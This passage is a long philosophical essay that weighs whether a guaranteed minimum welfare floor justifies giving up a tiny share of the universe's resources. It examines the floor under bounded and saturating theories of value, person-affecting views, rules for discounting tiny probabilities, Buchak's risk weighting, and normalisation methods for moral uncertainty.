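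Separate aggregation becomes still more demanding if the limit on how much bads can count is greater than the limit for goods, or if bads have no limit at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it plausible that one can always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it bigger. If so, no amount of good could outweigh enough bads. But a limit on bads is also troubling, because in a world near that limit, it could be right to add any amount of suffering for the sake of a small good.

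On joint aggregation, a little suffering doesn't matter much, and this is the only kind of bounded view they examine that makes a near-best future easy to reach. Their main objection to it is "scale tipping". Suppose a universe has a million galaxies of bads and exactly enough galaxies of goods to cancel them, so that it is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star turns it into a mostly-great future. A defender could reply that such an even balance across millions of galaxies is extremely unlikely, but that doesn't explain why one star should make so much difference. Raising the upper bound on value would make the jump smaller, but value would then be nearly proportional to resources again, so losing the last billionth of resources would again lose about a billionth of the value.

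Joint aggregation also risks favouring extinction. If the value of goods has a low upper limit and the disvalue of bads has none, a small chance of an enormous dystopia can outweigh a large chance of utopia. A floor that raised the chance of survival would then do harm unless it also made dystopia less likely.

### The saturation view

Most ceilings on value seem arbitrary, since it is hard to say why value should stop increasing after six stars, or after a billion galaxies. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes that value has a limit because there is only so much worthwhile variety. MacAskill developed this proposal with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and describes the paper as a first draft that probably contains errors.

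The draft begins by comparing two worlds of the same size. One contains a huge range of different people, all with excellent lives. The other contains only copies of the happiest of them. The world of copies has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality, yet it seems worse. Forethought compares the copies to replicas of Michelangelo's *David*, which have some value, though each additional one adds less.

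The formal view arranges every possible type of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience adds intensity to its own point and to a small neighbourhood around it, in proportion to how good it is. A saturation function φ then converts intensity into illumination, which rises quickly at first and levels off at 1. Positive and negative experiences have separate intensities, I⁺ and I⁻, and C(s) is the most value available at type s. The value of a world is

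V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds.

MacAskill illustrates this with a colour wheel under many tiny lamps. Each new experience brightens the lamps near its own colour, but lamps that are already bright hardly get brighter. In a toy version with nine cells, copies of a single life can't raise the total above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

Here, the brighter the landscape would have been, the smaller the share of its value that is lost with a billionth of its intensity. Suppose a region has intensity x and φ(x) = x/(x + 1), as in the toy version. Losing a billionth of the intensity then loses about 10⁻⁹/(1 + x) of the region's value. In a dim region, where x is close to zero, that is a full billionth, as on the total view. At x = 1 it is half a billionth, and at x = 999 it is a trillionth.

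The draft's preferred view is "soft saturation", on which value stays proportional to intensity until a region is nearly full. One example is φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), where x is intensity. With this function, losing a billionth of the intensity lowers the region's value by a fraction 10⁻⁹/(1 + x¹⁰). This is 99.9% of a billionth at half brightness (x = 0.5) and about a thousandth of a billionth at x = 2.

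Nobody knows how bright a settled universe would be, but the draft's illustrative magnitudes allow a rough guess. On those magnitudes, nearly filling the landscape would take about 10²⁴ forms of life or experience, and a type might need about 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to its limit, which makes 10⁶⁰ experiences in all. The reachable universe has room for 2 × 10³¹ biological people at a time. If each lives a century, there would be 2 × 10³⁸ lives over a billion years, and about 6 × 10⁴⁷ experiences at one per second. The landscape would stay almost completely dark, and losing 20 galaxies would remove the full billionth of value. Bostrom's figures for simulated minds multiply the total by 10¹⁵, to 6 × 10⁶², or 600 times the number needed. If those experiences were spread evenly over the landscape, the loss would be only about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the value under the toy function. What the view implies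 about the floor could therefore depend on whether the future population is mostly digital, and on magnitudes that MacAskill offers only as examples.

The loss also depends on what the floor prevents. The figures above apply if the lost galaxies would have held more of what exists everywhere else. But the loss could be far more than a billionth if they would have held the only examples of some kinds of experience, since a small, varied population can cover more of the landscape than an enormous uniform one. People could avoid most of that loss by creating the rare kinds elsewhere and giving up duplicates instead, unless the floor bans those kinds throughout the universe. On the saturation view, a floor that forbids unusual ways of living is therefore worse than one that only uses galaxies.

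Aliens affect the saturation view less than they affect other views that cap the value of the whole universe, because they change the value of what we add only if their experiences resemble ours. This also partly answers the objection about ancient Egyptians, whose lives would affect the value of ours only if we were making near-copies of them. An infinite universe is a harder problem for the view. Forethought allows that other civilisations may already have filled every region of possible experience that we could reach. In that case, the 20 galaxies and the other 19,999,999,980 would all add nothing, or only an infinitesimal amount on a more refined version of the mathematics.

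When MacAskill (2026) posted a summary of *The Saturation View* to the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers doubted that variety has value in itself. Paolo Lammens argued that we imagine being bored in a uniform world and fail to hold welfare constant, as the comparison requires, so we count boredom twice. This is a fair worry about thought experiments on repeated bliss, but it is weaker against the case of the copies, since none of them need know that the others exist. Lammens also called it ad hoc to assume that barely good experiences occupy a small part of the landscape. MacAskill partly accepts this, since he defends the assumption partly by saying that it avoids conclusions we find repugnant.

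Tobias Häberli raised a more serious difficulty. If enough similar lives exist far away, adding another deep and happy life, or another life of torture, barely changes the value of the world, though the torture is no less bad for the victim. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that, if the relevant regions are already full, it could be good to move infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person could eat an M&M. MacAskill calls this problem "cheap suffering" and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. He replies that any view with a limit on bads will have similar implications if it also maximises expected value, and that views without such a limit are fanatical about preventing suffering. Cheap suffering matters for a floor because the worse the future already was, the less a guarantee against further suffering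 of the same kinds would be worth. Ordinary bounded views that put no limit on bads don't have this drawback.

### People who will never exist

A person can also deny that losing the 20 galaxies makes the outcome worse without believing that value is bounded. The introductory article *population ethics* discusses whether adding people with good lives makes the world better. On person-affecting views, it generally doesn't, because an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If the galaxies are lost, the 2 × 10²² people who would have lived there will never exist, so the outcome isn't worse for them.

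Whoever would otherwise have owned the galaxies then bears the loss. If the eight billion people alive today had equal shares of the reachable universe, each would give up about 250 stars out of 250 billion. It is hard to think of anything a person could do for her own benefit with 250 billion stars that she could not do with 250 fewer. In exchange, she would be guaranteed never to fall below a decent minimum.

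These views also place less value on the rise in the chance of a good future, the benefit that matters most to a total utilitarian. If the bad outcome is that everyone now alive dies, and only those people count, a rise of one in two billion saves four of them in expectation. The guarantee itself, however, is worth a great deal to ten billion recipients. Their welfare is nearly the whole case for the floor on these views, though it barely counted in the total utilitarian's case.

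That holds only if the recipients count, and they may not. A floor for the long-term future would mostly protect people not yet born, and a permanent institution would change who meets whom and therefore who is born. The people living under it in a thousand years would not exist without it, so it does not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. On a strict version of the view, neither they nor the people in the 20 galaxies count in the comparison.

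Many people avoid this result by accepting an asymmetry, on which there is no reason to create a happy life but a strong reason not to create a miserable one. The asymmetry suits a floor well, because miserable lives that the floor prevents count in its favour and happy lives that it prevents don't count against it. The philosopher Simon Knutsson similarly thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone else's negative welfare, and argues that a satisfactory theory need not allow such trades. Anyone who agrees would not leave a person in misery for extra happiness elsewhere, whether in 20 galaxies or 20 billion.

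It is hard to explain how adding a happy person can be neutral. Suppose we could create Ann with a good life or with an even better one. If creating her with either life were exactly as good as not creating her, the two lives would have to be equally good, and they aren't. Defenders usually answer that creating Ann and not creating her are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This keeps the view consistent but weakens its support for a floor. If losing 2 × 10²² possible people makes the world incomparable with how it would have been, adding a benefit for ten billion people may still leave it incomparable. The floor would then perhaps be permissible, but not better.

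Rights-based views reach a similar verdict. People who will never exist hold no rights, so losing the foreclosed fraction wrongs nobody. A person entitled to a decent minimum can claim it no matter how many other people the resources could have supported. Such views would judge the floor by how it treats people who do exist, including anyone who loses property to it or is coerced by its enforcers. The size of f would matter only through its effects on those people.

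These traditions offer less guidance on how large the future population should be. The Crooked Timber blogger John Q (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, notes that Rawls's theory of justice avoids questions about population and that virtue ethics sheds little light on them. Forethought suspects that even a strongly non-consequentialist view needs some substitute for the idea of a better outcome, because otherwise it couldn't explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion who are somewhat unhappy. A defender of rights could explain this without valuing extra happy lives, because tortured people have complaints and people who are never created don't. But if her substitute also made a settled universe better than an empty one, giving up the 20 galaxies would again mean losing something of value, and she would have to say how that loss compares with a person's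 claim to a decent life.

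## Views that limit the influence of tiny probabilities

Someone who rejects the 0.001% gamble on a near-best future can keep the total view, with no ceiling on value, by giving very small probabilities less weight than they get in an expected value calculation, or no weight at all.

It isn't obvious that this should affect her view of a floor. Fanaticism concerns tiny chances of vast value, whereas a floor with f at a billionth imposes a tiny loss that is certain if the future goes well. In expected value, giving up 20 galaxies out of 20 billion is exactly as bad as a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all 20 billion. Someone who ignores one-in-a-billion chances would prefer the gamble, because she counts it as no loss. (Moorhouse and MacAskill's way of measuring value makes the two losses equal by definition, so she can't use it here, but on the total view she can add up welfare instead.)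 A risk-averse person might prefer to give up the 20 galaxies. A floor imposes a certain loss and may also change a probability very slightly, so a rule that treats certain losses differently from tiny chances of loss can count for or against it.

As before, the calculations about floors are illustrations and not the cited authors' own.

### From Buffon to Monton

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in a letter of 1714. He was responding to a puzzle now known as the St. Petersburg game, in which a player wins $2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on the nth toss. Each possible n adds one dollar to the expected winnings, since 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If we ignore very long runs of tails, the expected winnings are modest.

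Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), collects several proposals for how small a probability must be to be ignored. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people don't think about. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. He regards a run of 50 tails with a fair coin, which has a chance of about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, as negligible, and he thinks people may, within reason, set their own thresholds. Monton thinks we ought to ignore small probabilities, while N. J. J. Smith holds only that we may.

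The case for a floor depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The break-even probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a million times Monton's threshold, so anyone who adopted his figure would apply the ratio test unchanged. The break-even probability would fall to his threshold only if the floor required two million stars instead of 20 galaxies. Buffon's threshold, by contrast, is 200,000 times the break-even probability.

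### Ignoring outcomes or ignoring states

Suppose the floor raises the chance of a good future from 0.5 to 0.5 + 10⁻⁸. This increase is 20 times the break-even probability, so the floor easily passes the ratio test. If we also adopt Buffon's threshold, we still have to decide what to ignore.

One option is to ignore improbable outcomes. In the version that Kosonen calls naive discounting, a person treats any outcome with a probability below a threshold as impossible, rescales the other probabilities to add up to one, and then maximises expected value. Without the floor, she has an equal chance of V and nothing. With it, she has a 0.50000001 chance of V less a billionth, and otherwise gets nothing. All these outcomes are likely, so she ignores none of them and accepts the floor.

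She could instead ignore improbable states of the world. A state settles what each of her options would lead to, and here there are three:

| State | Probability | Value without the floor | Value with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future is good either way | 0.5 | V | V less a billionth |
| The future is good only with the floor | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | V less a billionth |
| The future is bad either way | 0.5 − 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

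The second state is far below Buffon's threshold, so she drops it. Of the two remaining states, the floor reduces value by a billionth of V in one and makes no difference in the other, so she rejects it. She would reject it even if it meant giving up only a single star, because she gives its only benefit no weight. So a rule that people adopt to avoid being fanatical counts against a floor that gives up very little and has a favourable expected value.

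Kosonen points out that discounting states is the natural way to express the idea that one should ignore very small changes in probability. She considers it as an objection to spending money on reducing existential risk. In her example, a donor named Shivani has $10,000, which could save 2.5 lives in expectation if spent on anti-malarial bednets. Kosonen estimates that the money could instead reduce the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe over the next century by 1 in 33,000 trillion through asteroid detection, 1 in 50 trillion through pandemic prevention, or 1 in 10 billion through work on AI safety. Monton's threshold would rule out only asteroid detection, whereas Buffon's would rule out all three and leave Shivani with the bednets.

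Discounting states also makes the verdict depend on how a floor achieves its effect. A harmless floor might save the future in one case in a hundred million and never damage it, while a riskier floor might save the future in 1% of cases and ruin it in 0.999999%. Both raise the chance of a good future by 10⁻⁸. But the riskier floor's chances of success and failure are both well above Buffon's threshold, so someone who discounts states would count them and accept that floor, while rejecting the harmless one. This preference seems hard to justify.

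### Cutting off the tails

Discounting improbable outcomes is more favourable to the floor, but the naive version is a poor theory. A half chance of a good future can be divided into countless more precisely described futures, each with a negligible chance, and a person who ignored all of them would have nothing left to evaluate. Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as the same outcome. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes before discounting any. This grouping would work for a floor only if each group kept the average value of its members, because almost any grouping would put V and V less a billionth together.

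A more serious defect is that the naive form can favour an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Kosonen shows this with a threshold of 3%. Ticket A has a 50% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying $100. Ticket B is the same except that in one state, which has a 1% chance, it pays $100 where A pays $10. Since the chance of $100 is below the threshold on both tickets, the discounter ignores that outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A is then worth 0.5/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and B is worth 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5. The discounter therefore prefers A, though B can't turn out worse. Using the improbable outcomes to break ties doesn't help, because the discounter already values A above B.

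In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a repair they call tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. A person ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and cuts the same small probability ε off each end. She then compares options by the expected value of what is left, and uses the extremes only to break ties. This method avoids the problem with the tickets and doesn't depend on how finely she describes the outcomes.

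Tail discounting hardly affects the running example. Cutting ε off both ends of a distribution with only two outcomes turns the ratio test into

d > f(p − ε) / (1 − f).

If p is 0.5 and ε is set at Buffon's threshold, the break-even probability falls from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.999 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same person would refuse the 0.001% gamble, because a 0.001% chance of a near-best future lies wholly within the tail. Tail discounting therefore lets her reject the gamble that made expected value look fanatical and still accept the floor, which is the strongest argument for it here.

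However, if most of the value of good futures lies in a few very good ones, ignoring the tail leaves out much of what a floor could prevent. Suppose the chance that people will use the galaxies in the best possible way is only 1 in 100,000. At Buffon's threshold, the tail discounter ignores that possibility and compares the floor only with more ordinary uses of its galaxies, so the floor seems to her to sacrifice less value than it does to a total utilitarian who maximises expected value. If she thought space settlement itself was that unlikely, the floor would seem to sacrifice nothing, since a civilisation confined to Earth would never have used the 20 galaxies. Kosonen argues that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that people will never settle space or create digital minds. She also estimates that if 11 billion people lived on Earth at a time for another 87,000 years, there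 would be about 12 trillion future people, far more than the 25 billion needed for Shivani's gift to AI safety to do more good than the bednets.

Tail discounting is less reliable in Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging, the case that most people want such a rule for. A stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a small payment. A tail discounter can ignore the promise only if she has no other reason to expect an outcome that good. But someone who gives even odds to a flourishing universe already expects far more happy days than that, so the stranger's offer falls well inside the range that she counts, and she may have to pay. Kosonen describes variants that rank gains and losses relative to a baseline instead of final outcomes. Someone using these variants would reject the stranger's offer whatever else the future holds. She would also reject the floor, if the baseline is what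 would happen without it, because a 10⁻⁸ chance of making all the difference lies at the extreme end of the possible gains.

Monton's lower threshold would let these variants and state discounting count the floor's benefit and still ignore the stranger's promise, if that promise is less likely than 1 in 2 quadrillion. But it would also let them count the 0.001% chance of a near-best future, as would Condorcet's threshold. To reject that gamble, a threshold must be above 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times the floor's effect on the chance of a good future. So if we discount the chance of making a difference, no threshold lets us both reject the gamble and accept the floor.

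### Buchak's risk weights

A gentler approach reduces the weight of small probabilities without ignoring any. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a person has a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. To value a gamble, the person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. Someone neutral about risk has r(p) = p, which gives ordinary expected utility. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) repeats Buchak's example of a risk-averse person with r(p) = p². If a fair coin toss yields ten units on heads and nothing on tails, this person values it at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 units instead of 5.

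For a floor, suppose again that a bad future has zero value and that utility is proportional to value. Then:

Risk-weighted value without the floor: p² × V

Risk-weighted value with the floor: (p + d)² × (1 − f) × V

The floor is worth adopting if (p + d)²(1 − f) > p². Dividing by p² and dropping products of tiny numbers leaves 1 + 2d/p − f > 1, so the condition is roughly

d > pf/2.

This is half the break-even probability under expected value. With p at 0.5 and f at a billionth, it is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in four billion. Squaring doubles the proportional effect of a small change in p but leaves f unchanged. For the same reason, this person considers a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything as bad as a certain loss of two billionths. Cubing instead of squaring would lower the break-even probability to pf/3. Risk aversion thus makes a floor more attractive, provided that the aversion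 applies to how the future turns out.

If she applied the same risk function to the difference the floor makes, she would reach the opposite verdict. Relative to having no floor, she has a 0.5 chance of losing a billionth of V and a chance d of gaining almost all of it. The loss gets a weight of 0.75 and the gain a weight of only d², so she would accept the floor only if d were at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, over 100,000 times the earlier threshold. The arguments of Greaves and colleagues against caring about the difference one makes oneself also apply here, and are a good reason to prefer the first calculation.

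Risk weighting of this kind doesn't remove fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas explain that the risk-weighted value of a payoff is r(p) multiplied by its utility. If r(p) is above zero and utility has no upper limit, a large enough payoff can outweigh any sure good. Squaring probabilities reduces the weight of the 0.001% chance from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. But on the population figures used earlier, the near-best future holds 2 × 10³¹ people against the utopia's 10¹¹, so on the total view the gamble is still 20 billion times better than the guarantee. Raising probabilities to the fifth power would make the guarantee better, but the gamble would win again if the future it offered were 100,000 times larger. A bound on utility would prevent this, with or without risk weighting.

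Baker presents a dilemma: either the risk function gives every possibility some weight and the theory stays fanatical, or it reduces small probabilities to zero and the theory is open to the objections to discounting. Beckstead and Thomas note that tail discounting is an extreme form of risk weighting in which r stays infinitesimally close to zero for probabilities up to ε.

### Pennies, cycles and pumps

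The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that discounting makes terrible gambles look like sure wins. His example, as Baker summarizes it, is a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom, which a discounter treats as a free penny. Someone who discounts states and rejects the floor makes much the same mistake when she keeps 20 galaxies and ignores a 1 in 100 million chance that she will lose all the others by doing so.

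Isaacs also raised a problem about repeated choices, and Smith and Monton replied that we should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. That is sensible for choices that recur. A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 3.6% over a year, and someone who ignored it each day would never buy life insurance. Similarly, 20,000 independent safeguards like the floor would together raise the chance of a good future by about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is above Buffon's threshold, and would give up about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of cosmic value. Someone who rejected each safeguard on its own would therefore accept all of them together. But a civilisation may adopt a permanent floor only once, and the reply doesn't help if there are no similar choices to group it with.

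Grouping creates a problem of its own. Kosonen imagines many asteroid defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid heading for Earth. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, the asteroid hits. If they consider their chances together, they fire and probably survive. But then a lone operator should do nothing, while one with thousands of distant colleagues should fire, even though her own chance of success is the same. The value of a floor would likewise depend on how many other safeguards people had adopted, including unrelated ones.

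A related problem affects the guarantee itself. Kosonen describes people firing guns into the air at a celebration. Each bystander has a negligible chance of being hit, but somebody very probably will be. Suppose that, without the guarantee, each of ten billion people has an independent one-in-a-million risk of destitution. At Buffon's threshold, each of them could ignore that risk and see no point in a guarantee, yet about ten thousand would become destitute. Someone who evaluated the guarantee for all of them together would foresee this loss.

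According to Baker, Cibinel argues that discounting either fails to avoid fanaticism or produces circular preferences. Kosonen's example shows how discounting states can produce such preferences. In the example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the discounting threshold is 2%.

- Ticket A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Ticket B always pays $10.
- Ticket C pays $1,000 on 1, and otherwise $1.

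Between A and B, the 2% chance just reaches the discounter's threshold, so she values A at $20 and prefers it to B. Between B and C, she ignores the number 1 and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. Between C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because the tickets differ on 2 but not on 1. She ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing, so her preferences form a cycle. She can avoid the cycle by defining the states once for the whole menu, but then adding C changes her choice between A and B. Similarly, proposing a third floor might change which of two others she thinks is better.

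The threshold still allows fanaticism just above it. Beckstead and Thomas observe that with a threshold of 0.00001, if value is unbounded, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of some finite payoff is better. Someone who discounts states at Buffon's threshold would give up as many as four million galaxies for a floor that raised the chance of a good future by 0.0001001, but not even one star for a floor that raised it by 0.0000999. Making the threshold vague would blur this jump, and Monton's idea that people may choose their own threshold would at least explain why they disagree about where it is. But Kosonen doubts that a personal threshold makes sense when the question is which option is morally better. A floor also binds people who would have chosen differently.

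Tail discounting avoids the circular preferences, but Kosonen shows that it is open to a money pump, a set of trades that leads someone to pay for what she could have had for free. Suppose someone who cuts 1% off each tail has a 98% chance of receiving $1 and a 2% chance of facing a coin toss that either gains her $1 or loses her $1 million. Her overall chance of the huge loss is 1%, which she ignores, so she prefers this arrangement to one that replaces the toss with $0. But if she reaches the toss, she will prefer to exchange it for $0. She can foresee this, so she pays a small fee now to ensure that nobody offers her the exchange, and ends up with the arrangement she already had, minus the fee.

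She could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to refuse the exchange, but then she would have to accept an even chance of losing a million dollars when she could walk away. Kosonen considers that untenable, since the loss could be arbitrarily large. Evaluating similar choices together doesn't help either. A discounter can fairly answer that people with unbounded utilities are vulnerable to money pumps even if they discount nothing, so this doesn't show that expected value is better.

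The example is still worrying for permanent guarantees, because their drafters must decide now what enforcers should do in emergencies that will probably never happen. If an emergency is unlikely enough, drafters who ignore tiny probabilities could choose a rule that is slightly more convenient the rest of the time but disastrous in the emergency. If the emergency arrived, they would want to change the rule but would be unable to.

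## Weighing moral theories on a common scale

Someone certain of a single moral view can judge a floor by that view alone, but the judgement is harder for someone unsure whether the total view or a bounded view is right. The best-known proposal for her is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. She averages each option's choiceworthiness across theories, weighting each theory by her credence in it, and picks the option with the highest average. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend MEC as the default method and depart from it only where the average isn't well defined.

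Baker describes a person who could lie to avoid trivial social awkwardness. This person has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics and two thirds in classical utilitarianism.

| | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 |

Telling the truth scores 10/3 + 2/3 = 4, and lying scores −100/3 + 4/3 = −32. She should therefore tell the truth, even though she thinks she probably ought to lie.

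The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on them. If we multiply both utilitarian figures by 1,000, utilitarianism still ranks every option and every gamble as before, but lying now scores 1,300 and telling the truth 670. MacAskill and colleagues describe theories of this kind as having an interval scale. If a function CW represents such a theory, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c. The scale has no natural zero or unit, like temperature in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. The choice of c is harmless because adding the same amount to every option leaves the differences between them unchanged. The choice of k matters a great deal because it determines how much the theory counts relative to its rivals, and a rule for making that choice is called a normalisation.

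It is hard to see where such a rule could come from. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider halving average welfare to quadruple the population. This is wrong according to average utilitarianism, but refusing is wrong according to total utilitarianism, because total welfare would double. Neither theory determines whether one mistake is worse than the other, and several philosophers have concluded that there is no answer.

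### The rules applied to the floor

Every normalisation can be written in the same form. If cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Vᵢ(A) is the value of option A on that theory, MEC selects the option with the highest

c₁V₁(A)/s₁ + c₂V₂(A)/s₂ + …

The rules differ in what they use for s, the difference in value that counts as one unit on each theory.

| Rule | s |
|---|---|
| Extinction to best | V(best feasible future) − V(extinction) |
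| Worst to extinction | V(extinction) − V(worst feasible future) |
| Worst to best | V(best feasible future) − V(worst feasible future) |
| Variance | the standard deviation of V, √(Σ mⱼ(Vⱼ − V̄)²), over a stated set of outcomes with weights mⱼ and mean V̄ |
| Common unit | the value of one small good on which the theories agree, such as one happy life |

These rules can give opposite verdicts on the running example. As before, the calculations for the floor are illustrations and do not come from the cited authors. Suppose the floor has no effect on the chance of a good future, and treat that future as certain for now. Our decision-maker has a credence of 0.1 in the total view and 0.9 in a bounded view. On the bounded view, the 20 galaxies have no measurable value, and the floor's benefit to ten billion people is worth 0.01 of the difference in value between extinction and the best future.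 A bounded view that aggregates goods and bads separately could imply this, because the misery of ten billion unprotected people would still count.

Scaling from extinction to best makes that distance 1 on both views. The floor gains 0.01 on the bounded view and loses 10⁻⁹ on the total view:

0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.009.

She should accept the floor, and she would need a credence of more than 99.99999% in the total view before she should refuse it.

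For a common-unit comparison, suppose both views agree about the worth of giving one person a good life. The floor is then worth 10¹⁰ lives on the bounded view and costs 2 × 10²² lives on the total view, where the benefit to its recipients is too small to affect the sum:

expected gain: 0.9 × 10¹⁰ = 9 × 10⁹ lives

expected loss: 0.1 × 2 × 10²² = 2 × 10²¹ lives.

Now she should refuse at any credence c in the total view for which c × 2 × 10²² is greater than (1 − c) × 10¹⁰, which means any c above about 5 × 10⁻¹³, or one in two trillion. If the good future had only a 50% chance of happening, the threshold would double to 10⁻¹².

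These verdicts rest on two very different exchange rates. If 10¹⁰ lives are 0.01 of the bounded view's range, the whole range is worth 10¹² lives. The total view's range is 2 × 10³¹ lives, the number of people the reachable universe could hold at one time. Scaling both views from extinction to the best outcome makes the two ranges equal, so one life on the bounded view counts as much as 2 × 10¹⁹ lives on the total view. At her credences, the verdict changes when the bounded view's whole range is worth about 2.2 × 10²³ lives, roughly the population of 220 galaxies.

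So she has to decide which idea she found plausible when she gave credence to a bounded view. It may have been that lives beyond some number add less than earlier ones, which is how a common-unit comparison represents the view. On the other rule, the bounded view also makes each early life astronomically more important than a total utilitarian thinks it is. I doubt many people drawn to a bounded view believe this. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that comparisons between theories should rest on the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that explain their verdicts. If the two views share an account of why a life is good and differ only on how lives add up, their content supports the common unit.

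Variance normalisation needs a set of outcomes. Take these four, with equal weight on each:

| Outcome | Total view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | about 0 | 0.8 |
| Settled universe, no floor | 1 | 0.99 |
| Settled universe with the floor | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Dividing by the standard deviations gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.41 − 0.1 × 10⁻⁹/0.50, or about 0.022 in favour of the floor. This result could in principle reverse if nearly all the weight were split evenly between extinction and the common-sense utopia. These outcomes differ very little on the total view, so dividing by its standard deviation would magnify small differences until the lost galaxies counted for more than the floor. But the settled universes would need a combined weight below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for this to happen.

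With two options, the choice of rule matters only if the theories disagree. Suppose the chance of a good future is one half and the floor raises it by one in a billion, twice the break-even probability. The total view then favours the floor by 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of cosmic value, and the bounded view favours it too. Both gains are positive and stay positive when divided by any positive units, so she should accept the floor under every rule in the table, whatever her credences. The rule could still matter if she had to choose between this floor and a larger one.

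### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar comparison with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. On one view, value has no limit in either direction. On another, it has a limit above and below. On the remaining view, goods have a limit and bads don't. Their illustrative values are:

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
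| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging these columns as they stand gives the common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53, so a guarantee of it would be as good as a 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction. But writing 1 in every column of the top row assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that choice entirely arbitrary.

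They then compare two options. The safety-focused one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

Scaling each theory from extinction to the best future strongly favours safety and makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction. Calculating from the paper's table gives averages of 0.53 for safety and about −333 for upside. Nearly all of the upside figure comes from one cell, the −10,000 for the worst future on the view that limits only goods.

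Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view that limits only goods both count bads without limit and agree on every choice that involves only bads, so it is natural to give the worst future the same disvalue on both. The two bounded views agree on every choice among good futures, so it is natural to give them the same upper limit. Combining these comparisons multiplies every value in the unbounded column by 10,000. Safety then averages about 167 and upside about 1,667, so upside, which had just looked worse than extinction, now has ten times the value of safety. The method works much like a common-unit comparison, since the common-sense utopia now has nearly the same value on all three views (1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others).

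In the paper's analysis, variance normalisation makes the two options almost equally attractive, with safety slightly ahead. This result depends on the distribution of outcomes the paper assumes. Equal weights on the four outcomes in its table would put upside ahead instead, by 0.46 to 0.35.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject every rule that takes its unit from the best or worst feasible future, because such a rule makes a theory's influence depend on the size of the universe. After the astronomical discoveries of the 1920s, someone using one would have had to divide the unbounded view's weight by over a billion in choices whose effects were of a known size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, because a bigger universe is not a good reason to ignore the view on which size matters most.

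If astronomers thought only 40 galaxies were within reach, and a floor would use 20 of them, our decision-maker would count the loss on the extinction-to-best scale as 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This is more than the gain of 0.009, so she would refuse the floor. If she then learned that she could reach 20 billion galaxies, she would count the loss of the same 20 as 10⁻¹⁰ and accept, though the floor would protect the same people and forgo the same number of lives. A floor defined as a fixed share of the universe avoids this reversal because the loss on that scale stays the same, but under a common-unit comparison the loss grows with the universe.

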